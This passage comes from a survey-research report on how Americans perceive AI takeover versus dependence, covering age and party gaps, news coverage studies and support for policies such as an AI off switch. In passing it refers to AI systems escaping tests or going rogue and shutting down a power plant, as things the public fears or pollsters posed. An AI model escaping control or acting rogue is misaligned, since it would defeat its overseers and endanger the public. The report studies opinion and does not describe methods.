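Much of young adults' greater fear of AI may reflect a broader expectation of disaster. In 2023, YouGov asked about human extinction before mentioning any cause, and 62% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 29% of those 65 and over. That 33-point gap is about the same as the 30-point gap for AI. Thirty percent of the younger group thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of the older group. However, the younger group was no more concerned than the older group about nuclear war.

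Annenberg's results show a similar pattern for expectations about AI. Adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to expect harm in each of the 13 areas covered by its two 2026 surveys, by an average of 17 points. In the three areas closest to dependence, which are education, the creative arts and mental health, the gap averaged 18 points. Young adults worry more about these areas, but hardly more than their gloomier view of AI as a whole would suggest. The largest age gap was on the environment, at 32 points.

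Young adults aren't pessimistic about every use of AI, however. More of them expected it to help medical research than to harm it, by 43% to 25%. General pessimism also doesn't easily explain why they were the least concerned age group in Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2025 and then quickly became as concerned as the oldest. If pessimism is the cause, it must have grown sharply among the young, or they must have begun to apply it to AI only recently.

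Young adults lean toward the Democrats, but party can't fully explain the age gap on education. Even if every adult under 30 were a Democrat and everyone 65 or over a Republican, the 13-point gap between the parties would account for only 13 of the 22 points between the age groups. The same is true of AI's overall effect on the country, where the party gap was 5 points and the age gap was 17. This conclusion could change only if the party gap were much larger at some ages than at others.

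Party can't explain the opposite pattern in AIPI's poll either, because the youngest and oldest groups had almost the same political makeup. The youngest group was 39% Democrats and 33% Republicans, and the oldest was 38% Democrats and 35% Republicans.

Most polls are too small to show whether young Republicans resemble young Democrats or older Republicans. AIPI interviewed only about 70 Republicans under 35, which would give a margin of error of about ±16 points. A gap between them and Democrats of the same age would have to exceed 20 points to be distinguishable from chance. Pew's 2025 survey, with 761 adults under 30, could detect a gap as small as roughly 10 points if about a third of them belonged to each party.

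## How news media present the two dangers

Few people have seen an AI system escape from a test, so most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from the news. The largest recent studies of AI news found only small differences between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in which of the two dangers they emphasized. Larger differences might have helped explain why political groups disagree. Both dangers got much less coverage than job losses, deception and privacy.

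### How a content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets and dates, decide what to look for, and record whether each article contains it. They may look for a topic, such as extinction, or a frame, which is a way of presenting a topic. For example, an article can frame AI companions as a treatment for loneliness or as a cause of it.

One important frame is whether AI is a passive tool or something closer to a humanlike "digital mind". *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) found that people disagree about this, based on an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and on interviews with AI professionals. Someone who sees AI only as a tool has little reason to expect a takeover, but could still worry about relying on it too much.

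Researchers usually have two people code some of the same articles to check that the categories are clear. Simple agreement can be misleading when a topic is rare. Suppose each coder marks 5% of articles as being about takeover, and the two disagree about 5% of all articles. They agree 95% of the time, which sounds excellent. But coders who marked 5% of articles at random would disagree about only 9.5% of them (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). A measure called Krippendorff's alpha, which is different from the alpha used for survey scales, takes this into account:

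alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 5 / 9.5 ≈ 0.47

Researchers generally want at least 0.8, so these coders would need clearer definitions.

Coding articles by hand is slow, and Haider et al. (2026) point out that it is hard to extend even to thousands of articles, while keyword counts handle context poorly. Some researchers now use an AI model to code the articles, then compare a sample of its answers with people's.

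### How much coverage each danger gets

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that described harms or risks of AI in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The model also summarized each harm in a sentence and assigned it to a category. Of the 16,312 articles with at least one harm, 50.6% mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal ones, such as bias and invasion of privacy.

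Existential risks, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilization, appeared in 7.2% of the articles. "Cognitive" risks, the category closest to dependence, appeared in 14.2%. This category includes reliance on AI at the expense of one's own judgment, loss of creativity or human connection, and harm to mental health. The figures for North America were almost the same, at 6.7% and 14.1%.

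GPT-4o made mistakes, but they don't explain the difference. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the summaries themselves, with an alpha of 0.97. Compared with their coding, 75% of the harms that GPT-4o labeled existential really were, and it found 95% of all the existential ones. For cognitive risks, the figures were 65% and 77%. Multiplying each share of articles by the first figure and dividing by the second gives a rough correction:

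existential: 7.2 × 0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 5.7%

cognitive: 14.2 × 0.65 / 0.77 ≈ 12.0%

The correction is rough because the error rates are for single harms, and an article can contain several. Some of the false existential labels may have arisen because the instructions to GPT-4o mistakenly defined existential threats as unequal access to AI. GPT-4o still found nearly all the true cases, apparently because the category's name was clear enough.

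More importantly, the cognitive category covers much more than dependence. It includes, for example, AI-generated images that make people feel worse about their bodies. Among the harms coded by hand, 38 were existential and 57 were cognitive. Of those 57, only 10 were about over-reliance, while 27 were about the loss of human qualities and 20 were about mental or emotional health. So news coverage mentioned dependence more often than extinction only if dependence is defined broadly.

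*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a six-country study by the same team, used different categories. The category covering over-reliance and loss of human agency appeared in 9.2% of American articles about AI's harms, the lowest share of the seven categories. Failures and limitations of AI systems appeared in 20.1%, but that category ranges from ordinary errors to AI pursuing its own goals, so it can't measure coverage of takeover. The two studies cover the same dates and use the same source of articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

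There is little evidence on how news media cover dependence on AI. Neither study counted articles about lost skills separately, and an article about AI making a skill less valuable could have been counted as an economic harm. The 27-country study had a category for harm to children, which contained only 2 of the 1,060 hand-coded harms, but it covered people using AI to exploit children, not children relying on chatbots. In the six-country study, GPT-4o identified over-reliance less accurately than any other category.

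Both samples end in October 2024, before the break-in at Hugging Face and much of the debate about AI companions. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring company CARMA, covers 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, also before the break-in. Its main theme is a shift from treating AI as a productivity tool to treating it as "strategic infrastructure", which fits neither fear.

Older research suggests that takeover has long been a minor theme in the news. A 2017 study by Fast and Horvitz, as summarized by Anthis and colleagues, covered 30 years of the New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hopes for AI in health care. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites a finding by Nguyen that 47% of articles centered on AI between 2010 and 2022 explicitly addressed risks, but Nguyen's four categories (cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and biased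 data) did not include takeover. *Disappointment or hype?*, an analysis of three leading American newspapers, found that coverage was mostly cautious and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

Some critics nevertheless think catastrophe dominates the coverage. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists headlines such as "AI could 'kill all humans' within next decade, researchers warn" and argues that such stories obscure present harms, including pollution, exploited workers and surveillance. Selected headlines can't show how common such stories are. Through October 2024, environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of articles in the 27-country study, but existential risk took up too little of the news to have crowded it out. The criticism may fit the news from the fall of 2026 better, after the resignations and warnings at AI companies.

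### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Allaham and colleagues took the political labels in both studies from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table compares outlets labeled "left" with those labeled "right" and leaves out those nearer the center. A positive gap means right-leaning outlets mentioned the risk more often.

| Risk mentioned | Sample | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
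| Misuse by malicious people | United States | 36.2% | 43.1% | +7 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | United States | 24.9% | 36.1% | +11 |
| Misinformation | United States | 21.6% | 20.8% | −1 |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | United States | 36.7% | 25.7% | −11 |
| Existential risk | 27 countries | 6.8% | 9.1% | +2 |
| Environmental harm | 27 countries | 2.4% | 0.7% | −2 |

The gap on existential risk is small, and chance alone could produce a gap of 2.4 points if each side contributed about 1,000 articles. Results for single regions can be even less reliable. In Australia and New Zealand, 23.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk and 61.5% mentioned societal risks. These percentages match 3 and 8 articles out of 13, so the sample may have been that small.

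Left-leaning outlets in North America mentioned cognitive risks in 17.1% of articles, a higher share than outlets of any other political leaning there. They may therefore have stressed dependence more than right-leaning outlets did, even though conservative family groups have warned about it.

Left- and right-leaning outlets may also write about different parts of each danger. Allaham and colleagues found right-leaning American outlets warning of an "existential catastrophe", while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. On dependence, left-leaning outlets wrote about doctors accepting AI's output without enough scrutiny, and right-leaning ones about loneliness and the loss of genuine human connection. This resembles the difference between fearing that people will lose skills and fearing that AI will replace relationships. But the researchers picked out these examples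 and didn't count how often each appeared.

Outlets differ more, and more clearly along partisan lines, on misuse and discrimination. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government would "make AI woke", while left-leaning outlets warned that AI would promote far-right content or discriminate against people of color. In surveys, the parties also divide more over familiar political subjects than over takeover or dependence.

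"Right-leaning outlets" is a misleading name for this American sample, however, because five websites (Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post) supplied 430 of its roughly 460 articles. NewsBusters exists to criticize liberal bias in the media, so one would expect it to object to an AI system recommending NPR. On the left, more than a third of the articles came from Mashable, which covers technology and entertainment. Most articles behind paywalls were missing. Labeling whole outlets is also imprecise because, as Haider et al. point out, an outlet's slant can vary by subject and change over time.

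Fox News, which has a much larger audience than those five websites, seems to present AI differently. In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) argues that since ChatGPT's release Fox has treated AI risk mainly as a threat from China, as overreach by "the Left" and as something for individuals to handle themselves. Neither takeover nor dependence is among these themes. Hansen is openly critical of the coverage, calling it a "red-techno scare", so the study is better evidence that these themes appear than that they predominate.

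Fox also interviewed the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 and warned of a takeover, according to an opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Daily Wire. The piece treats the warning as hysteria and criticizes the Wall Street Journal for not mentioning until the tenth paragraph of its article how briefly the researcher had worked at Anthropic. Allaham and colleagues' method would probably count such a piece as mentioning existential risk, even though it dismisses the risk. Right-leaning outlets could therefore mention extinction more often while taking it less seriously.

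For the master's thesis *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used software to score how positive the wording was in 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Tone became slightly more negative over the period, by a similar amount in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Language about the future became more positive, especially in centrist outlets. But these scores don't show whether an article is about an AI takeover or about layoffs.

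### Age and science fiction

There is little data on where different age groups get their news about AI. Younger Americans generally get more of their news from social media and older Americans get more from television, but both studies by Allaham and colleagues used only online news articles. The studies could therefore miss much of what shapes opinion among the youngest and oldest Americans.

Young people may see warnings about takeover that never appear in a newspaper. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety advocates were sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers such as the YouTuber Hank Green. One eight-week fellowship required participants to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe. These efforts can't explain why, in April 2023, young adults were already twice as likely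 as the oldest group to fear extinction by AI.

Writers use science fiction both to describe an AI takeover quickly and to make it sound silly. PJ Media mentioned Skynet to tell readers not to worry about it, while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that smarter-than-human machines are no longer science fiction. Films also depict dependence on AI. In *WALL-E*, people have relied on machines for so long that they can barely walk, and in *Her*, a man falls in love with an operating system.

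It is less clear how often news coverage draws on such stories. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova examined how British news portrays AI as a threat that could take over the world, who promotes this idea and whose views are missing. Because the study starts from coverage of that threat, it can't show how much of all AI news such coverage makes up. The 27-country study cites earlier research that found little sign of the news media embracing doomsday scenarios, including a 2022 report on Germany titled *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*. Most of these studies analyze only text, so they would miss an alarming picture above a sober article.

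### One poll, several headlines

Futurism put a skull above its article on Politico's September 2026 poll, under the headline "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI". Anadolu Agency's report on the same poll, which The Express Tribune published, had the headline "Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity".

The poll found that 17% of adults thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which both articles rounded to about two-thirds. Landymore wrote in Futurism that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. That leaves 15% who gave some other answer or had no opinion.

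Anadolu's headline is accurate. Its subheading, "About two-thirds of respondents warn of moderate risk", is less so, because only 26% chose "moderate" and the rest of the 63% saw a greater risk. Neither article gives the full wording of the question. Anadolu's paraphrase refers to a moderate "risk" and Futurism's to a moderate "chance", which sounds more like a probability.

Futurism's headline goes well beyond the results. Neither article mentions a question about terror or any other emotion. Adults who answered "almost certain" or "significant" made up 37% of the total. Even if all of them were terrified, more than half of those who saw only a moderate risk would also have to be terrified to make a majority. The word "now" also suggests an increase, which a single poll can't show.

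An editor could have used the same poll to calm readers. In it, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain and 63% did not, which is coincidentally the same percentage behind Anadolu's headline. The headline "Most Americans don't see a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity" would have been just as accurate.

Landymore also wrote that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying" and pointed to the 48% who wanted to pause AI development. That is more than the 31% who wanted to continue, but less than half. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

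### Whether coverage changes opinion

YouGov found that fear of extinction rose among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, although right-leaning outlets mentioned extinction slightly more often through 2024. If people simply absorbed the fears they read about, conservatives should have become at least as afraid as liberals. Some of the articles may have dismissed the danger, or coverage could have changed after the samples ended. Most conservatives may also never have read the five websites that dominate the American sample.

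Readers' worries can also affect coverage, because editors have reason to publish more about a danger once readers are worried about it. Worried readers may also look for outlets that take the danger seriously. The September poll shows how hard it is to separate these effects from the effect of coverage on readers. Warnings from AI companies made news, Politico asked the public about them, and the answers became news that could worry more people.

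A content analysis measures what outlets publish, but it can't show who read the coverage or what those readers believed beforehand. Researchers could learn more by tracking the same people's news habits and fears over several years, or by randomly assigning people to see different messages in experiments.

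## Which safety policies go with which fear

In surveys, people who see more risk in AI are much more likely to favor slowing or banning it, but there is little sign that the kind of danger they have in mind determines which policies they support. People who expect children to grow attached to chatbots have an obvious reason to restrict chatbots, as do people who expect AI to escape human control to want an off switch. But people can also want an off switch without expecting to need it.

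### Predicting support for a slowdown or a ban

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, by Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), has the most detailed model of this support. It uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from online panels, conducted between May and July 2023 by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI. For most questions, respondents rated their agreement with a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

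Three statements about public campaigns and government regulation measured support for slowing AI down. Another three measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centers that could train it, and sentient AI. Support averaged 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for the bans, both somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging answers to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. People agreed most strongly with the statement about future generations (5.07) and least with the one about extinction (3.86). None of the statements mentioned lost skills or relationships, so the model can't compare fear of takeover with fear of dependence. It also can't isolate fear of extinction, because people who agreed with one statement tended to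 agree with the rest.

The survey also measured trust in governments, in AI companies and in AI itself. The questions about companies included whether their developers put safety over profits and whether they could control every version of their AI.

Background traits such as age, gender, income and politics explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. Adding trust raised these shares to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. This order understates the importance of risk, because trust gets the credit for anything the two explain jointly. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, so by itself it would explain

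slowing: 0.60² ≈ 36%

bans: 0.64² ≈ 41%

Trust and background together then add only about 10 points for slowing AI and 5 for bans. Among otherwise similar people, those who scored 1.6 points higher on risk scored about 1 point higher on support for bans.

Politics barely helped predict support for the policies. Conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did when the model included only background traits, but that difference would explain about 1% of the variation in support. When the model also included trust and perceived risk, politics had no clear effect on support for either policy. However, the survey was done before liberals became more afraid of extinction than conservatives, so politics might predict support for a ban better today. A model that held perceived risk constant might not show this, because it would compare only liberals and conservatives who were equally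 worried.

Bullock and colleagues' finding that people with more trust in government are more supportive of regulation holds only among people with similar trust in AI companies and AI. Without that adjustment, people who said they trusted governments were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because they tended to trust companies and AI too. Only one of the three questions used to measure trust in government asked about trust, while the other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the trust question, the effect in the full model was weaker.

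### How support depends on the alternative

Large majorities support safety rules in general. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. That month, CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

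A poll can make caution look more popular if the only alternative it offers is unattractive. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in 10 voters preferred careful development, while two in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who wanted a moderate pace would probably have chosen "careful".

AIPI tested this more directly in June 2026 by asking the same voters to compare different pairs of policies. Voters preferred a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems, until research proved it safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore both cite accurate figures from the same poll. Quinnipiac's 30% is closer to the 21%, probably because its respondents could also choose a slowdown.

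Opposition to data centers depended less on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centers without AI regulation, 57% of AIPI's voters preferred no new ones in their community. This fell to 38% when the alternative included safety rules and help for workers. The 19-point drop is less than half the 42-point drop for the AI ban, perhaps because safety rules don't address some objections to a nearby data center, such as noise or higher electricity bills.

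Support for testing can also withstand counterarguments. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, presented 1,202 adults from opt-in panels with five arguments for and five against a plan to test AI before anyone could use it for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing, but more people found the supporting arguments convincing, and 79% favored the plan in the end. Most people evidently saw merit in both sides, so those who find an argument for regulation convincing in a poll may not reject the case against it.

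Distrust of the government doesn't seem to stop people from wanting rules for AI. In spring 2026, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government to regulate AI properly. In September, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards. If distrust was as common among those surveyed in September as among voters in the spring, at least 49% of adults held both views (63 + 86 − 100). The word "independent" may have made the standards more acceptable to people who didn't want the government to set them.

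### Takeover policies and dependence policies

The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for limits on chatbots for children, has best compared policies against different dangers. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, including a national sample, and asked whether companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations. Nationally, 69% supported penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was 70% both if AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide and if it gave instructions to a terrorist.

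These three situations resemble takeover, dependence and misuse, yet voters treated them almost identically. Support for punishing the company was lower when the harm was a major error in a legal case (58%) or incorrect study help for a student (43%). Voters seem to have responded more to how serious the harm was than to whether an AI system, a vulnerable user or a criminal was involved. But all five questions were about punishing a company after something had gone wrong. People might distinguish more between these dangers when deciding what to prohibit in advance.

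In the same survey, 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends or companions, 40% outright and 23% with exceptions. Another 30% thought AI companions were all right if they didn't replace human friends, and 7% saw them as a solution to childhood loneliness.

| Policy | Main danger | Source and date | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | Takeover | AIPI, June 2026 | 86% |
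| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | Takeover | AIPI, June 2026 | 82% |
| Penalties if AI goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | Takeover | Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | 69% |
| Stopping powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | Takeover or misuse | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 30% |
| Legal liability for harm to children | Dependence or misuse | Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | about 80% |
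| Penalties if AI persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide | Dependence | Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | 70% |
| No AI companions for children, with or without exceptions | Dependence | Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | 63% |
| Penalties for incorrect study help | Dependence | Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | 43% |
| Penalties for giving instructions to a terrorist | Misuse | Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | 70% |

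The two most popular policies in the table aim to prevent takeover, but their questions were also the easiest to agree with. AIPI presented the off switch without an argument against it. It gave arguments for and against a bill requiring safety tests, which 71% supported, and shared international safety standards, which 55% supported. These policies also differ from the off switch, so the counterarguments may explain only part of the drop in support.

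The institute's earlier polling produced even more lopsided results on dependence. Toscano and Stone write that Americans favored a ban on sexual chatbots for minors by 9 to 1, and by the same margin wanted chatbots to have a legal duty to serve their users' best interests. A ratio like this doesn't show how many people were undecided, since it would still be 9 to 1 if 63% agreed, 7% disagreed and 30% weren't sure.

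Offering an alternative might reduce support for bans on children's chatbots, as it did for AIPI's ban on more powerful AI. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the pro-innovation think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parents who would choose a ban over no protection might prefer controls they could set themselves.

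Support for these limits may also have little to do with AI. Pew's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Anderson, 2026) found more support than opposition across major partisan and demographic groups. People who want children off social media would probably want them off AI companions too, whether or not they think AI makes people dependent. They wouldn't necessarily favor limits on adults.

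### Party and age

The divisions over policy don't match the divisions over fear very well. In the table, the youngest group is aged 18 to 34, except in the last row, where it is 18 to 29.

| Policy or opinion | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Youngest | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" | AIPI, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 74% | 94% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | AIPI, June 2026 | 84% | 83% | 76% | 91% |
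| Required safety tests, after arguments on both sides | AIPI, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 46% | 83% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | AIPI, June 2026 | 73% | 56% | 64% | 74% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, over mandatory safety measures | AIPI, June 2026 | 26% | 18% | 24% | 21% |
| Tests for AI that makes important decisions | Program for Public Consultation, August 2025 | 81% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
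| Treaty requiring a human decision before weapons fire | Program for Public Consultation, August 2025 | 77% | 75% | 77% | 73% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 74% | 70% |

Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on testing, an off switch or keeping humans in charge of weapons. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the June poll, calls partisan differences "negligible". That is fair for those policies, but less so for a ban. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation, and chance could explain a gap of only about 10 points.

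The AP-NORC poll that Labow reports shows a similar pattern. The parties gave similar priority to human control of AI but differed by 22 points on whether AI was developing too quickly. They want much the same safeguards but disagree about how much progress to give up for them.

Republicans and Democrats also disagree about whether the government has done enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 22-point gap on this question, more than different expectations of AI can explain. In the same survey, 22% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats expected AI's effect on the country to be positive. If equally hopeful Republicans and Democrats answered alike, the gap could be at most 7 points. It would be that large if everyone who expected a positive effect thought the government had done enough and everyone else thought it had done too little.

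Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as different attitudes to regulation or to the administration in charge of it. The form of the question may have increased the effect of party, because people can hardly answer it without judging Trump's government. They wouldn't have to do that to answer a question about testing an AI system before a bank can use it.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023, before Trump returned to office. They also found that parties can disagree about regulation without having different fears. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation. The gap narrowed from 32 points to 16 in a year, as support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans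 and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

The evidence on age is less consistent. In AIPI's poll, the youngest voters supported required tests much less than the oldest did, but they were also unusually unconcerned about AI compared with young people in other polls. Annenberg's random sample is a better guide, and the 4-point gap it found between the youngest and oldest adults could easily be due to chance. In the University of Maryland survey, the young supported testing at least as much as the old.

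Both parties also support action on children and chatbots. Toscano and Stone found that both Trump and Harris voters were more inclined to support candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. This makes it seem less likely that conservatives want protection from dependence more than others do, even though a conservative institute has been one of the main advocates for it.

### Whether states should make the rules

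Either fear can lead people to oppose preemption. A federal law that blocked state AI rules could stop a state from restricting chatbots for children or requiring safety plans from the most advanced AI companies. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety alone and warns that such laws could become a costly patchwork.

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. It would have denied federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure to states that passed AI regulations. According to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 after officials in both parties, including 17 Republican governors, objected.

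Most voters also thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home (62% in Toscano and Stone's survey). Toscano and Stone's institute campaigns against preemption, but they say they tried to word the survey neutrally, and some respondents complained that it was biased in favor of the AI industry. Still, asking whether states should be "free" to regulate AI sounds different from asking whether companies should have to follow 50 sets of rules.

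AIPI offered voters a middle option, letting states regulate AI until Congress passed a law, and half chose it. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules without that condition, and 16% didn't want states to regulate AI at all. So 70% opposed blocking states immediately, but most of them seemed willing to accept a federal law later. Sixteen percent of Democrats and 20% of Republicans rejected state regulation altogether, a gap that could be due to chance.

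In spring 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, while 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. Many people seem to object to preemption mainly when no federal rules would replace the state laws. If so, they might support a strong federal law that replaced state rules on chatbots or advanced AI.

### Why popular policies say little about fear

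When almost everyone supports a policy, people with one fear can't be much more supportive than everyone else. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 33% of adults were more concerned about autonomous AI agents than about humans using AI to do harm, and 86% supported independent safety standards. Suppose that every person in the 33% supported the standards. Support among everyone else would still have to be

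(86 − 33) / 67 ≈ 79%

Putting autonomous agents first could therefore raise support by at most 21 points, and the real difference is probably much smaller. Support for safety standards is a very weak indicator of which danger a person fears more.

A more divisive policy leaves more room for the two groups to differ. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. If all of them were among the 33% who were more concerned about AI agents than about human misuse, 91% of that group would have wanted to stop (30 / 33), and nobody else would have. The real difference is surely smaller, but comparing the two groups' answers on stopping would be much more informative than comparing their answers on safety standards.

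Near-universal support can also come from people with opposite views of AI. Those who expect a takeover may want an off switch as a last defense, while those who find the idea absurd may see no harm in having one. They could stop agreeing if the off switch made AI much more expensive or less useful.

### Correlation and cause

Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell from their data whether fear causes support for restrictions. Someone who distrusts technology companies may both expect their products to do harm and want the government to restrain them, even if neither opinion causes the other. The researchers tried to account for this by including trust in their model, but three questions about AI companies can't capture everything that makes a person suspicious of them.

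Support for a policy could also increase fear of AI. An illustrator who wants to stop AI because it threatens her income might become more willing to agree that it will harm future generations. She would then score high on both perceived risk and support for a ban, but her views on policy would have come first.

Some of the correlation may come from a habit of agreeing with statements. In the same survey, average agreement was 4.90 with regulation to slow AI and 3.40 with a statement opposing it. Consistent answers would add up to 8, but these add up to 8.30, so people agreed slightly too often. This habit would affect the questions about bans more, because agreeing with any of them meant supporting a ban. The correlation with risk was indeed a little higher for bans than for slowing AI, but the habit looks too weak to explain most of either correlation.

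Some evidence suggests that support for a policy can rise even when general fear does not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People may have learned more about data centers or become worried about something specific, such as electricity costs.

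Fear and support for regulation did rise together among the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed. The share expecting AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, while support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Fear may have caused some of this support, but the release of ChatGPT between the surveys could also have increased both separately. Experiments that randomly assign which danger people read about can better separate these explanations.

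### Fear without priority

Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. It helps explain why politicians can ignore a policy that most voters support. Of the 27% of voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction by AI likely, few were among the 6% who put AI in their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction likely without naming AI, so only about 2% did both. The share who named AI was therefore

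among those who thought extinction likely: 2 / 27 ≈ 7%

among everyone else: (6 − 2) / 73 ≈ 5%

Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to make it a priority. The figures are small and rounded, so the difference means very little.

This apparent mismatch has several possible explanations. The result doesn't show when people expected extinction, and someone who thinks it is centuries away may reasonably care more about rent. Respondents could name only two issues, so the result also leaves out anyone who would have put AI third. Some people may say "likely" in a poll without believing it strongly enough to act on it.

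Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see it affect their own lives, and compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The AI poll gives this idea a little support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. The poll ended before the break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings, so AI may have become more important to voters since.

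Toscano and Stone think AI already affects votes. They randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, then asked people whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost support even among Republican-leaning voters. But the question drew people's attention to AI, while real voters also consider prices, immigration and the candidate's character. The researchers advise treating such answers with caution.

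Parents may think about dependence more than extinction. When Toscano and Stone asked parents what worried them about their children's future, 39% chose the way technology is changing childhood. That was fewer than chose health (51%) or crime (50%), but more than chose society's morals (33%) or climate change (21%). The answer covered all technology, including phones and social media, and parents could choose more than two worries, so the 39% isn't comparable with the 6% who named AI in The Argument's poll.

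## Whether messages about takeover or dependence change policy support

People who see more danger in AI also want stricter rules for it, but frightening people may not increase support for those rules. Experiments so far suggest that warnings about catastrophe make people somewhat more worried about it. There is much less evidence that such warnings change which policies people want, and researchers have barely tested messages about dependence.

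### What random assignment adds

If a poll finds that people who have read about AI takeover are more likely to want a ban on advanced AI, the reading may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen to read about takeover because they already disliked AI. In an experiment, a computer randomly chooses who reads about takeover. If there are enough people, both groups will contain similar shares of Democrats, retirees and habitual worriers, and will also be similar in ways nobody measured. If the readers then support a ban more than the others do, either the text or chance caused the difference, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

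Comparing a message's effect on different parties takes far more people than measuring its overall effect. An experiment with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans that is just large enough to detect a 5-point increase in overall support could only detect a difference in effect between the parties of about 10 points. This is because the estimate for each party is less precise and the two errors combine. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many people.

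### Whether takeover stories distract from other harms

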